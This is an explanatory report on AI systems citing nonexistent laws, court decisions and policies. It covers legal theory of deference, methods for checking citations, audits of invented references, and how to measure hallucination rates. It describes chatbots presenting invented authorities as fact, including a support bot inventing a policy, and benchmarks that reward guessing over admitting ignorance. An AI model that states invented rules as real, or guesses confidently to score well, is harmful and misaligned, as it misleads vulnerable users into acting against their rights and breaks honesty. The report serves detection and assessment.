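# Invented laws, policies and official directives in AI output: how people defer to them and how to assess the harm

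## What an invented authority is, and what it means to defer to one

An invented authority is a nonexistent law, court decision, policy or official directive that an AI system cites in its output. Lawyers have put such citations into court filings often enough that Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, treats them as part of a wider contamination of professional knowledge. People without a lawyer can also get invented rules when they ask a chatbot about their rent, benefits or a refund.

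In a made-up case, a tenant receives an eviction notice, types its wording into a chatbot and asks how long she has. The chatbot answers, "Under section 903 of the Housing Act, you must leave the property within seven days of receiving this notice." The Housing Act in this example ends at section 80, and the law gives her two months. She has paid her rent, her child is ill, and before reading the answer she meant to stay and dispute the notice.

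A chatbot runs on a language model, a computer program that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. They then train it further towards answers that people or other programs rate highly. When the tenant asks her question, the model computes a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern (an act, a section number, a duty, a deadline), and a model can complete that pattern whether or not anything in the statute book matches. Haber calls this pattern-matching by probability, as opposed to retrieving verified knowledge. Many chatbots now search the web or a legal database before they answer, which gives the model real text to draw on, but the model still composes the answer and can still get it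 wrong.

Researchers call false content a hallucination when a language model presents it as fact without having been asked to make anything up. The model produces false section numbers by the same process as true ones, so fabricated content has the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. This makes it hard to spot, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out.

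No company can have its staff read every answer its chatbot gives, so companies and researchers use graders. A grader is a person or an AI model that scores outputs for quality or harm, usually against written criteria called a rubric. AI graders can also sort other material, such as the 1,339 reported AI incidents that Ibrahim and colleagues had three models sort by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The models received identical instructions, an incident counted only if all three agreed, and one of the researchers then validated the ratings. Scoring the harm of the answer given to the tenant would be harder, because the grader would need to know whether section 903 exists and what a tenant is likely to do after reading about it. Neither can be determined from the answer alone.

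### Kind, fault and origin

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) acknowledges that, after three years of court cases, there is still no agreed taxonomy of these errors. An assessor can cover most of what matters with three scales.

An invented authority can be a court decision, a statute or regulation, an official directive (such as a ministry's circular or an agency's order), or an organisation's own policy. The kind of authority determines whom it would bind if it were real and where anyone could look it up. Governments publish their statutes, but a company's internal policy may not appear in any public register.

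Cases also differ in what is wrong with the citation. Section 903 in the tenant's answer does not exist. The output could instead have cited a real section 12 but put "seven days" in quotation marks where the act has "two months", or quoted section 12 correctly when it governed only holiday lets. In both cases section 12 would be a misdescribed authority, which is a real law that an output misquotes or cites for something it does not say. If section 12 had once set a seven-day limit that parliament later repealed, the output would have accurately reported a real law that was no longer in force. Of these four cases, only section 903 is an invented authority. An existence check, which means looking up the cited authority in an official or complete register, catches section 903 at once. It will not by itself catch a misquotation or a misdescription, because section 12 exists.

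A single court case can involve several of these faults. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by Charlotin, sorts them into fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented authorities, and its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists all three. One borderline example is a made-up case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, which Lexis, a legal research service, plans to label separately, according to UNC Law Library. This hybrid belongs with the invented authorities because the named decision never existed.

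The remaining scale is origin. The chatbot's answer to the tenant came from the model's error. A landlord could get the same sentence by asking a chatbot to draft a notice citing a section he knows is fictitious, in which case the output is a forgery rather than a hallucination. The tenant is in the same position either way, but the blame and the remedy differ. A model can also pass on an invention that began elsewhere, for instance when the tenant pastes in the landlord's letter and the chatbot explains its fictitious section as if it were real. Haber worries most about this repetition, because a false citation gains credibility each time another document repeats it.

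### Why an invented rule differs from an invented fact

Suppose the output had instead contained the false claim that most landlords in the city change the locks after seven days. The tenant could weigh that against what she knows, perhaps that her landlord is slow to act, or she could decide to take the risk. A rule leaves less room for her own judgment, because lawmakers intend it to settle what people must do, whatever they think of its merits.

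The classic analysis comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997), the Spanish translation of an essay he published in 1982. Hart argued that someone who gives a command intends it to cut off the hearer's own deliberation about the pros and cons, not to enter that deliberation as the weightiest item. He called such reasons peremptory, though "pre-emptive" is now the more common word. He also called them content-independent, meaning that the same person can issue unrelated commands and intend each one as a reason to act. By contrast, a man who shuts the window because he is cold has a reason that depends on what shutting the window does, and it gives him no ground for opening it. A section of a statute that specifies seven days would bind just as firmly if parliament had written seventy.

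Joseph Raz developed the idea further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) describes a Razian duty as an ordinary reason to do something combined with a second-order reason not to act on certain competing reasons, especially convenience and preference. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may not care about water toys and still treat the ban as settling the matter, because the board is better placed to run the marina and has, ideally, already considered the members' reasons. Raz calls such rules opaque because a complete statement of the rule does not show what is good about following it.

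Opaqueness makes an invented rule hard to catch by reading it. Real law contains short deadlines and strange exceptions, so a harsh or pointless-looking section is only weak evidence that it was made up. The tenant cannot safely conclude that section 903 is not the law because it makes no sense, so she has to check its source. Raz holds that people benefit from an authority's decisions only if they can find out what it decided without reopening the dispute it was there to settle. On Hart's view, a legal duty is valid if it passes the legal system's own tests, such as enactment by parliament. The tenant might still have some duty to obey an unjust law, but section 903 passes none of these tests and so imposes no legal duty on her.

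This theory concerns what rules are for, and nobody has tested it on tenants. Its strong form is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some philosophers who deny that it is ever reasonable to exclude valid reasons entirely, and others who think a rule creates only a presumption against acting on them, which the right evidence can rebut. On this milder view, the tenant can still consider her sick child and her paid-up rent, and something glaring in the answer might prompt her to do so. Even so, she needs a reason to reopen the question, which she would not need if the answer had invented only a fact. Fear also discourages her from reopening it. Hart regarded threats of punishment as a fallback for people who do not accept a command as such, and a tenant who finds section 903 outrageous may still fear that bailiffs will arrive on the eighth day.

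The chatbot has no right to command anyone. In their 1959 classification of social power, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven separated legitimate power, which rests on a belief that someone has the right to tell one what to do, from expert power, which rests on a belief that someone knows more. *A Few Words on Authority* reports a parallel distinction in legal philosophy, between a ruler who is in authority and an expert who is an authority. The tenant's answer draws on both kinds of power. She believes, on doubtful grounds, that the chatbot knows housing law, and therefore believes that she is under an order from the legislature. The two sources of power are closer together when customers ask a company's own chatbot about company policy, as with Air Canada's mistaken answer about refunds, because the customer may reasonably suppose that the company is stating its own rules.

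### What the tenant might do

People use "trust", "reliance" and "deference" almost interchangeably in conversation. An assessor needs to keep them apart, because they predict different behaviour.

| Term | Meaning | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Thinking that a claim is true | She tells her sister that the law gives her seven days. She may still stay put. |
| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to a source | She takes her next question to the chatbot and does not ring a tenants' advice line. |
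| Reliance | Measurable use of an AI's answer in one's own decision | She had planned to dispute the notice. After reading the answer she books a van. |
| Compliance | Doing what a rule, order or request demands, whether or not one believes it is right | She is out by the seventh day, possibly cursing the section as she goes. |
| Deference | Accepting a claim or following an instruction because of its apparent source, without judging its content | She takes the deadline as settled because the answer names a section of an act. |

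The definition of trust follows *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which also cites earlier findings that people may accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly treats trust as a general attitude and reliance as something researchers observe each time a person accepts or rejects a piece of advice. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts. The students were comparing answers and had no home at stake, but the mechanism would also fit a tenant who thinks a solicitor is more reliable than AI but cannot face ringing one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that saving time has a similar effect.

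Compliance is the easiest of the five to observe, but it explains the least about why a person acted. A neighbour who sees the removal van cannot tell whether the tenant deferred to the section, feared the landlord or had a new flat waiting. Philosophers make a related point that obeying someone requires doing what they order because they ordered it. To detect deference, one would keep the advice the same and change its apparent source. If the tenant would have ignored "you should probably leave within a week" but starts packing when the same deadline comes with a section number, she is packing because of the number. A section number is an authority cue, meaning any feature that signals institutional backing, such as an agency's name, a citation or official wording.

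### When deferring is reasonable

Deference is not a mistake in itself. Lange (2025) observes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people rely on lawyers to interpret statutes, often without understanding any of the reasoning. Hardly anyone could check most of the law that applies to them. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working matters out alone, unless deciding for themselves matters more. Real housing law can serve the tenant in this way. She wants fair warning and a proper hearing, and a fixed procedure will usually get her closer to both than improvising would. *Against Deference to Authority*, which argues from justified habits of obedience, likewise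 holds that law helps citizens do better than deliberating alone would.

But that justification covers only directives that an authority has actually issued. The tenant defers to the legislature about what she must do and to the chatbot about what the legislature enacted. Her reasons for deferring to the legislature don't justify deferring to the chatbot.

Lange argues that a user should treat a reliable AI system's output as one strong reason among her others. On the opposing view, the output should replace her own reasons, since mixing in her inferior judgement only lowers her accuracy. Lange rejects this mainly because such systems are opaque and give few signs when they fail. The user should hold back from deferring where the question lies outside the system's validated domain, where the system shows bias or recurring errors, where a comparably reliable source disagrees, or where she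 has evidence that the output probably does not reflect. The first condition may be enough reason for the tenant to hold back, unless someone has validated the chatbot on her country's housing law. A call to the advice line would supply the conflicting source. Lange admits that the standard is demanding in practice, and a frightened person holding a notice is not well placed to apply it.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, set a simpler condition: deferring to a tool is legitimate when the user understands well enough what it does and cannot do. Few people seem to check what AI tells them. Lack and colleagues cite a figure of less than 1 percent of users clicking through to the source from Google's AI summaries, though many of those searches must have been too trivial to check. They also compare a chatbot with a washing machine that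 misjudges when its cycle will end. The owner sees the error every week and soon learns to discount the display. But a tenant may face eviction only once in her life, and if she moves out on the seventh day, she may never find out that section 903 did not exist.

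## Checking whether a cited law, case or policy is real

Someone assessing the chatbot's answer about section 903 needs to find out whether the section exists, whether it contains any words the chatbot put in quotation marks, whether it supports the claim about seven days, whether it is still in force, and whether it applies to this tenant where she lives. This is a sensible order because existence is quick to check, and if the section does not exist, the other checks are unnecessary. If it does exist, the other checks are still needed, and they take more reading and judgment.

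### Five checks and how each can fail

The quickest way to check whether an American court decision exists is Citation Lookup, a free tool on CourtListener, the non-profit Free Law Project's database of court opinions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes two ways to use it. On the website, a user pastes in a citation and sees the case it leads to. If the user pastes in a longer passage, the tool looks up only the first citation and leaves the rest unchecked. Software developers can submit an entire brief, and the system compares every citation with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find.

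A case citation gives the volume and page where a decision is published. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court Opinions* page, for example, lists *State v. Elseman* at 322 Neb. 412, which means page 412 of volume 322 of the Nebraska reports. An invented case can carry a citation that belongs to a real one. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which did not exist. According to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a US federal appeals court ruling, the citation led to a different, real case, and the brief named a real federal judge as a member of the panel. An assessor therefore has to confirm that the case found at the citation has the same parties, court and year.

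A web search is a poor way to check whether a case is real, because invented cases now appear in genuine documents, including the rulings that condemn them. The District Court of Nebraska's order in *Mundy v. Clickstop, Inc* (2025) discusses citations that are wrong or do not exist. Editors at Westlaw, a commercial legal database, kept them in the text because they are part of the official record, and added a warning. Anyone who searches for one of those names may therefore get a hit in a respectable database. Confirming that a case is real requires finding the decision itself, not just a document that mentions it.

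To check a quotation, the assessor opens the cited authority and searches for the words. The court in *Fletcher* did this with a lawyer's reply brief and listed 16 invented quotations, four of them attributed to one genuine Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*. An exact search can miss a true quotation if the writer used brackets to change a word or the scanned text has a broken line, so it helps to search for a short, distinctive phrase. A match can also mislead, because the words may come from a dissent or from a passage where the court describes an argument before rejecting it.

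Someone has to read the cited authority to check whether it supports the claim. Elrod listed five further misrepresentations in the *Fletcher* brief. In one, the lawyer cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision reversing sanctions, when the court had affirmed them. A lookup would easily have found *Lewis* but would not have revealed the error.

People can easily confuse this check with the quotation check, as a lawyer did in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and he filed a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the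 false descriptions of the cases. An assessor checking only quotations would have passed the corrected brief. Some of the invented quotations in *Fletcher*, by contrast, were close to good law, because the Supreme Court did hold in *Fox v. Vice* that a defendant can recover only the fees a frivolous claim caused.

A decision can also support a claim only in part, and competent lawyers may disagree about how broadly it applies. A tenant will find it even harder to distinguish what the court decided from what it remarked on in passing. She could ask an AI model to read the decision, but she would then have to check the model's reading too. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer blamed her errors on six "publicly available" sources, two of which were generative AI products.

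Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated the decision. Commercial citators require a paid subscription. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to prepare. Even the best models' citations need this check, since Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator may not yet show a very recent reversal, and a warning flag may concern a part of the decision unrelated to the claim. For a statute, the assessor needs the current consolidated text and any amendments that the publisher has not yet added to it.

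The last question is whether the authority applies to this person and place. Nobody can look up the answer, because it depends on facts about the person. Several decisions cited in the *Fletcher* brief came from federal appeals courts in other regions, so they could not have bound the *Fletcher* court even if the lawyer had quoted them accurately. For the tenant, the answer might depend on when she signed her lease, whether the landlord lives in the building and which region she is in. She may never have told the chatbot any of this. Asking her a few questions will help an adviser more than checking any register. Occasionally an assessor can settle this question first, since an assessor who sees that the chatbot has cited another country's housing act can stop there.

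### Some authorities are much easier to check than others

Court decisions have the largest searchable registers, though none is complete. CourtListener holds opinions from state courts and the US Supreme Court, but its dockets and filings are mostly federal because the states, unlike the federal courts, do not collect theirs in one system. Hicks points out that people file the vast majority of cases in state courts. New decisions also take time to appear. For example, a copy of the Nebraska list whose newest entry is at page 460 of volume 322 would lack every later decision in that volume.

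Statutes are easier to check in one respect, because an official code is meant to be complete and its sections run in order. Anyone who opens the tenant's Housing Act can see that it stops at section 80. If an assessor has the right act and edition and cannot find a section in the official code, that is strong evidence that the section does not exist. Local by-laws and regulations made under a statute can be harder to find.

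Agency guidance is scattered across the websites of ministries and agencies, which publish circulars, manuals and letters and then move, replace or withdraw them. Failing to find "Circular 14" is weak evidence that it was invented, because the agency may have archived it or sent it only to local offices. Often an assessor can find out only by asking the agency.

Internal policies often have no public register. A company may publish its refund terms but keep its staff instructions private, so an outsider cannot tell an unpublished policy from an invented one. A support bot for the code editor Cursor told customers about a policy that did not exist, and the company had to disown it. The customer's best check is to ask the organisation in writing and insist on an answer from a person, since the same bot may repeat the invention if asked again.

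These differences distort what anyone knows about the problem. Lawyers file their citations in public, opponents have a motive to check them against a register, and courts write down what they find, so Charlotin's database could pass 2,000 decisions. No one checks chatbots' answers to tenants or benefit claimants this way. Even in court, detection is less consistent than one would expect from the totals. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the court, while preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten more that misrepresented the law. The opposing lawyer had not raised any of them, and one of the judges asked why.

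Invented court decisions are the best-counted kind of invented authority, but they may not be the most common or the most harmful. Invented benefits rules could be far more common without showing up in any count. They could also do more damage, because when a person gives up a claim over an invented rule, there is no opponent or court to catch the error. No one has the figures to show this, but an assessor should not treat a lack of recorded cases of invented circulars or company policies as evidence that models rarely invent them.

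### An audit of 111 million references

The largest check anyone has run on whether references in AI-era writing exist covered scientific papers. Scientific references are not authorities in the sense used here, since nobody has to obey a journal article. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which are preprint servers where researchers post manuscripts before formal publication, and from a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

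They began by searching for each reference's title in an index built from two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1 percent of the references. Many of the rest were real but cited non-academic sources or had titles the software had extracted badly. An AI model removed the non-academic references, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9 to 2.33 percent. Cleaning up the titles and searching again reduced it further to 1.54 percent. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and accepted any that had a matching record or whose title was cited consistently by several papers.

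Some references failed to match database records even before ChatGPT was released, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, and their share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the ordinary error rate and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trends held to the end of the year.

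They consider this a lower bound, because their matching allowed for misspellings and checked only titles. The timing of the excess is consistent with AI being the cause, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), but the method does not directly show that AI caused it. The method estimates how many references in a large collection are invented but does not identify which ones, which limits its use for assessing a single document.

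Existing safeguards stopped few of the invented references. The researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Yet they estimate that 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, perhaps because moderators there do not systematically audit reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. The two percentages describe different servers, so multiplying them would be wrong. Either one shows that a citation in a screened or published paper may still be invented.

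Most of the growth in invented references came from papers in which only a small share of the references were invented, and very little came from papers full of them. An assessor who checks three of forty citations and finds them real therefore can't assume the other thirty-seven are real. A familiar name doesn't show that a reference is real either. When invented references named real researchers, those researchers tended to be unusually productive and highly cited, and the fictional *Varghese* panel likewise included a real judge.

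Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to a best case because it has good indexes and layers of review, and that invented content is probably more common in legal filings, government reports and company documents. This is debatable for court decisions, which also have large registers that opposing parties have a reason to check. The argument is stronger for agency guidance and internal policies.

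### What "not found" is worth

Even a good register can mislead an assessor who forgets how rare invented citations may be. Take 1,000 citations, of which 20 are invented and 980 are real, and a register that lacks 3 percent of real authorities. A search flags all 20 invented citations. It also flags 3 percent of the 980 real ones, which is about 29. The chance that a flagged citation is invented is therefore

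20 ÷ (20 + 29) ≈ 0.41

or about 40 percent. Most of the flags fall on genuine authorities, even though the register holds 97 percent of them. The result depends heavily on both starting numbers.

| Invented citations per 1,000 | Real authorities the register lacks | Invented citations flagged | Real citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 20 | 29 | about 40% |
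| 20 | 0.5% | 20 | 5 | about 80% |
| 20 | 20% | 20 | 196 | about 9% |
| 200 | 3% | 200 | 24 | about 89% |

The figures are illustrative. A near-complete statutory code might resemble the row with 0.5 percent missing, and a patchy archive of agency circulars might resemble the row with 20 percent missing. The bottom row could describe a document whose author is known to have pasted in unchecked AI citations. In such a document, the same "not found" result deserves much more weight.

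The audit shows the problem at full scale. Its first search failed to match about 49 references in every 1,000, while the researchers' estimate for arXiv in August 2025 was about 4 invented references in 1,000. Had they labelled every failed match an invention, more than nine labels in ten would have been wrong. (The comparison is rough, because the 49 covers all four collections and several years.)

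A "found" result is far more reliable, at least as evidence that the citation exists. In the first row, the register holds about 951 of the 1,000 citations, and all of them are real unless the register itself contains fakes. Fake entries are a growing worry in science, where Zhao and colleagues found more and more Google Scholar entries that correspond to no publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

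The 49 flagged citations need to be checked again before anyone accuses a lawyer or marks down a model. Searching another register will clear many of the genuine ones, though fewer than multiplying the registers' miss rates would suggest, because registers tend to have the same gaps, such as old, foreign and unpublished decisions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) studied 69,557 academic citations produced by ten AI models. When three or more models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 percent. The study also tested a classifier that used only the text of the citation. It ranked an invented citation as more suspicious than a real one about 88 percent of the time, or 83 percent for models not included in its training data, mainly because invented references listed fewer authors. Case citations have no author list, so the classifier would need retraining before it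 could be used on a legal brief. Neither method replaces opening the source, but both could help decide which citations to open first.

### Real cases with false law attached

Existence checks are becoming less useful for another reason. In February 2026 Elrod wrote that AI errors in court filings are now often invented quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which she considered harder to recognise than fake cases. Every case cited in a brief could therefore pass a lookup even if those cases did not support the brief's argument.

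Later filings fit her description. In October 2026, *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that West Virginia's Supreme Court had confronted a lawyer over misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points, the court's own numbered statements of the law in its decisions. The Delaware court ruled on the *Leiske* brief the following month. The cases cited in both filings were real. Some filings contain both fabricated cases and misrepresented real ones, with more of the latter. Charlotin records a British immigration case from November 2025 with one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones, and the New York brief had three fabricated and ten misrepresented.

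This does not prove a trend. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covered May 2023 to mid-December 2025, still found fabricated citations to be the most frequent type. The evidence for a change since then is one appeals court's observation and a series of individual cases, which is weaker than a count of each type over time. Misdescriptions may also have been common all along and gone unnoticed while the fake cases drew attention. Zhao and colleagues believe that in science, real citations attached to claims they do not support already outnumber nonexistent ones.

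There are still good reasons to expect a shift from fake cases to misdescribed ones. A model that searches a legal database before answering has real cases to cite, but it can still misdescribe them. Lawyers who have heard about *Mata* may look up the cases before filing, which removes the fake ones but leaves the misdescribed ones. If so, the share of misdescribed authorities would rise even if models misdescribed cases no more often than before.

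Rules written to catch fake cases may miss real authorities that are misdescribed. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's new court rule requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lookup can confirm that an authority exists, but it is less clear how much reading "accurately cited" demands, and a lawyer in a hurry could take it to mean only the right name and page number. Similarly, if the chatbot had misdescribed the real section 12, the tenant could have looked it up, seen that it existed and felt surer of the seven-day deadline.

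### A fake citation does not prove that AI wrote it

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court struck the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from.

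Her denial also leaves the matter open, because it covers only the writing of one section. It would be literally true even if someone had used AI for the research, or if she had copied the citations from another document AI had helped produce. A person can also invent a case, or garble a real citation so badly that it can't be found in any register. The court did not have to decide which explanation was right, because a lawyer must verify her authorities however she obtained them.

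The same court had been stricter in March 2026 in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* lists fictitious cases, misdescribed holdings, and invented quotations from real cases, Nebraska statutes and court rules. That lawyer also denied using AI. Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (2026) reports the court's finding that his explanations "lack credibility". But the court called the brief only "potentially AI-generated", as quoted in Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026).

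People who compile lists of AI errors sometimes blame AI without confirmation that it was used. Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of AI incidents, included *State v. Smith* among 48 cases it presents as documented and named generative AI as the system involved. It did so even though its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial and its published method excludes rulings that leave the origin of a false citation open. Newsroom America could not tell whether software or an editor had made the mistake. Other compilers are more open about doubtful cases. Charlotin lists rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some unconfirmed ones, a decision he calls a judgment call. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes its cases collectively as suspected and confirmed.

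The type of error can help an assessor judge whether it came from AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* observes that a fabricated citation is more likely to come from generative AI than from a human mind, while lawyers distorted the meaning of real cases long before AI. A fictitious decision is therefore fair grounds for asking whether the writer used AI, and much stronger grounds than a misdescribed real one. If misdescription is becoming the most common error, it will get harder to attribute errors in finished documents to AI. An assessor who has the chatbot's log avoids this difficulty, because the log shows what the model wrote and whether the user had supplied the false citation first.

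## Measuring how often AI models invent authorities

A log can show what happened in one conversation, but a housing charity deciding whether to put a chatbot on its website needs a rate, such as how many of the next thousand answers will cite a nonexistent law. Published hallucination rates for legal work range from about 1 percent to 88 percent. Models differ, but much of the variation comes from what researchers counted as an error and what total they divided the errors by.

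### Why models produce citations they have not learned

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text and easily picks up the rigid form of a citation. But it can't work out from patterns that *State v. Elseman* starts on page 412 and not page 413. It can get that right only if the fact was in its training text, preferably many times.

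Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example of such arbitrary facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They prove that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, because a text that mentions many birthdays only once has probably left out many others. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, provided that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in that text, which standard pretraining encourages. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the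 example of references to articles that do not exist.

This suggests that in law, models will do well on a famous Supreme Court decision, which thousands of documents cite, and badly on a county by-law or agency circular that someone posted online once. But this is an inference from birthdays, and legal citations are not quite as arbitrary, since later cases, for example, appear in higher-numbered volumes. The theorem also sets a floor for wrong answers of every kind, not only invented authorities.

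The floor applies only to a model fresh from pretraining. Developers could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know". They can push models in that direction during a second stage of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this.

### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at best. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers compete on these scores.

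A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is right. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

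With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. With no penalty, t is 0 and the expected score is p, the chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Even a model with a 5 percent chance of naming the correct section of the Housing Act would score higher, on average, by naming one than by abstaining.

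A tester who thought a false eviction deadline did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good would set the confidence threshold, t, at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would match the real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the application and the user. They propose that testers choose a threshold and state it in the instructions, so that everyone knows when a guess is worth making.

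Their argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in finished chatbots comes from that reward rather than from gaps in the training text or a failed search. Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because a search can find nothing useful, and guessing then still scores better than admitting ignorance.

### How to run a measurement

An assessor should include questions with known answers, such as how much notice section 12 requires. A chatbot that refused every question would never invent a law, but these questions would show that it is useless. The questions should cover both famous and obscure provisions, since the theory predicts more errors on the obscure ones.

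Other questions should be about a law that does not exist, and their wording affects what they measure. "What does section 903 of the Housing Act require?" names an invented section, so a model that answers as if the section were real repeats an invention rather than producing one. "Which section of the Housing Act makes tenants leave within seven days?" leaves the model to supply the number. If no section does so, any number in the answer is wrong, and checking the act will show whether the model invented a section or misdescribed a real one.

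To test a customer support chatbot, an assessor can give it all of a company's policies and ask about something they don't cover, such as whether a customer can exchange a gift card for cash. In a good answer, the chatbot says that the policies don't address this and offers to pass the question to staff. Because the assessor has all the policies, any other policy the chatbot cites must be invented.

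The assessor should test the product people use, with web search on if they have it on, and ask each question several times because the same model can give different answers. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a low rate of invention. If the true rate were 3 percent, 100 independent questions would still turn up no inventions about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Finding none in 100 questions therefore cannot rule out a chatbot that invents a law for 30 of every 1,000 tenants.

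Checking every citation by hand is slow, but AI checkers are not yet a full substitute. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested several on 1,300 excerpts. Most came from genuine appeal briefs, and the researchers had planted errors in half of those. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4 percent of the bad citations, but its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was only 55.0 percent. Together, these figures imply that about four in ten of its flags were right. Such a checker could produce a list for a person to review, but counting every flag as a bad citation would greatly overstate the rate.

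### One set of answers, four rates

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 legal questions. It answers 70 correctly, gives 12 answers that each contain one invented authority, and replies "I don't know" to 18. Each of the 82 answers cites five authorities, which makes 410 citations.

| What the 12 inventions are divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 12 ÷ 410 | about 3% |
| Questions asked | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
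| Answers given | 12 ÷ 82 | about 15% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |

All four rates are correct. A court clerk who has to look up citations needs the rate per citation, while a tenant who will act on one answer should care about the rate per answer. The bottom row measures how often the model invents an authority when it lacks the right answer, and this rate can rise even as the chatbot gets safer. If a new version answered 90 questions correctly, invented an authority in 6 and declined 4, the number of inventions would have halved, but the bottom rate would have risen from 40 to 60 percent.

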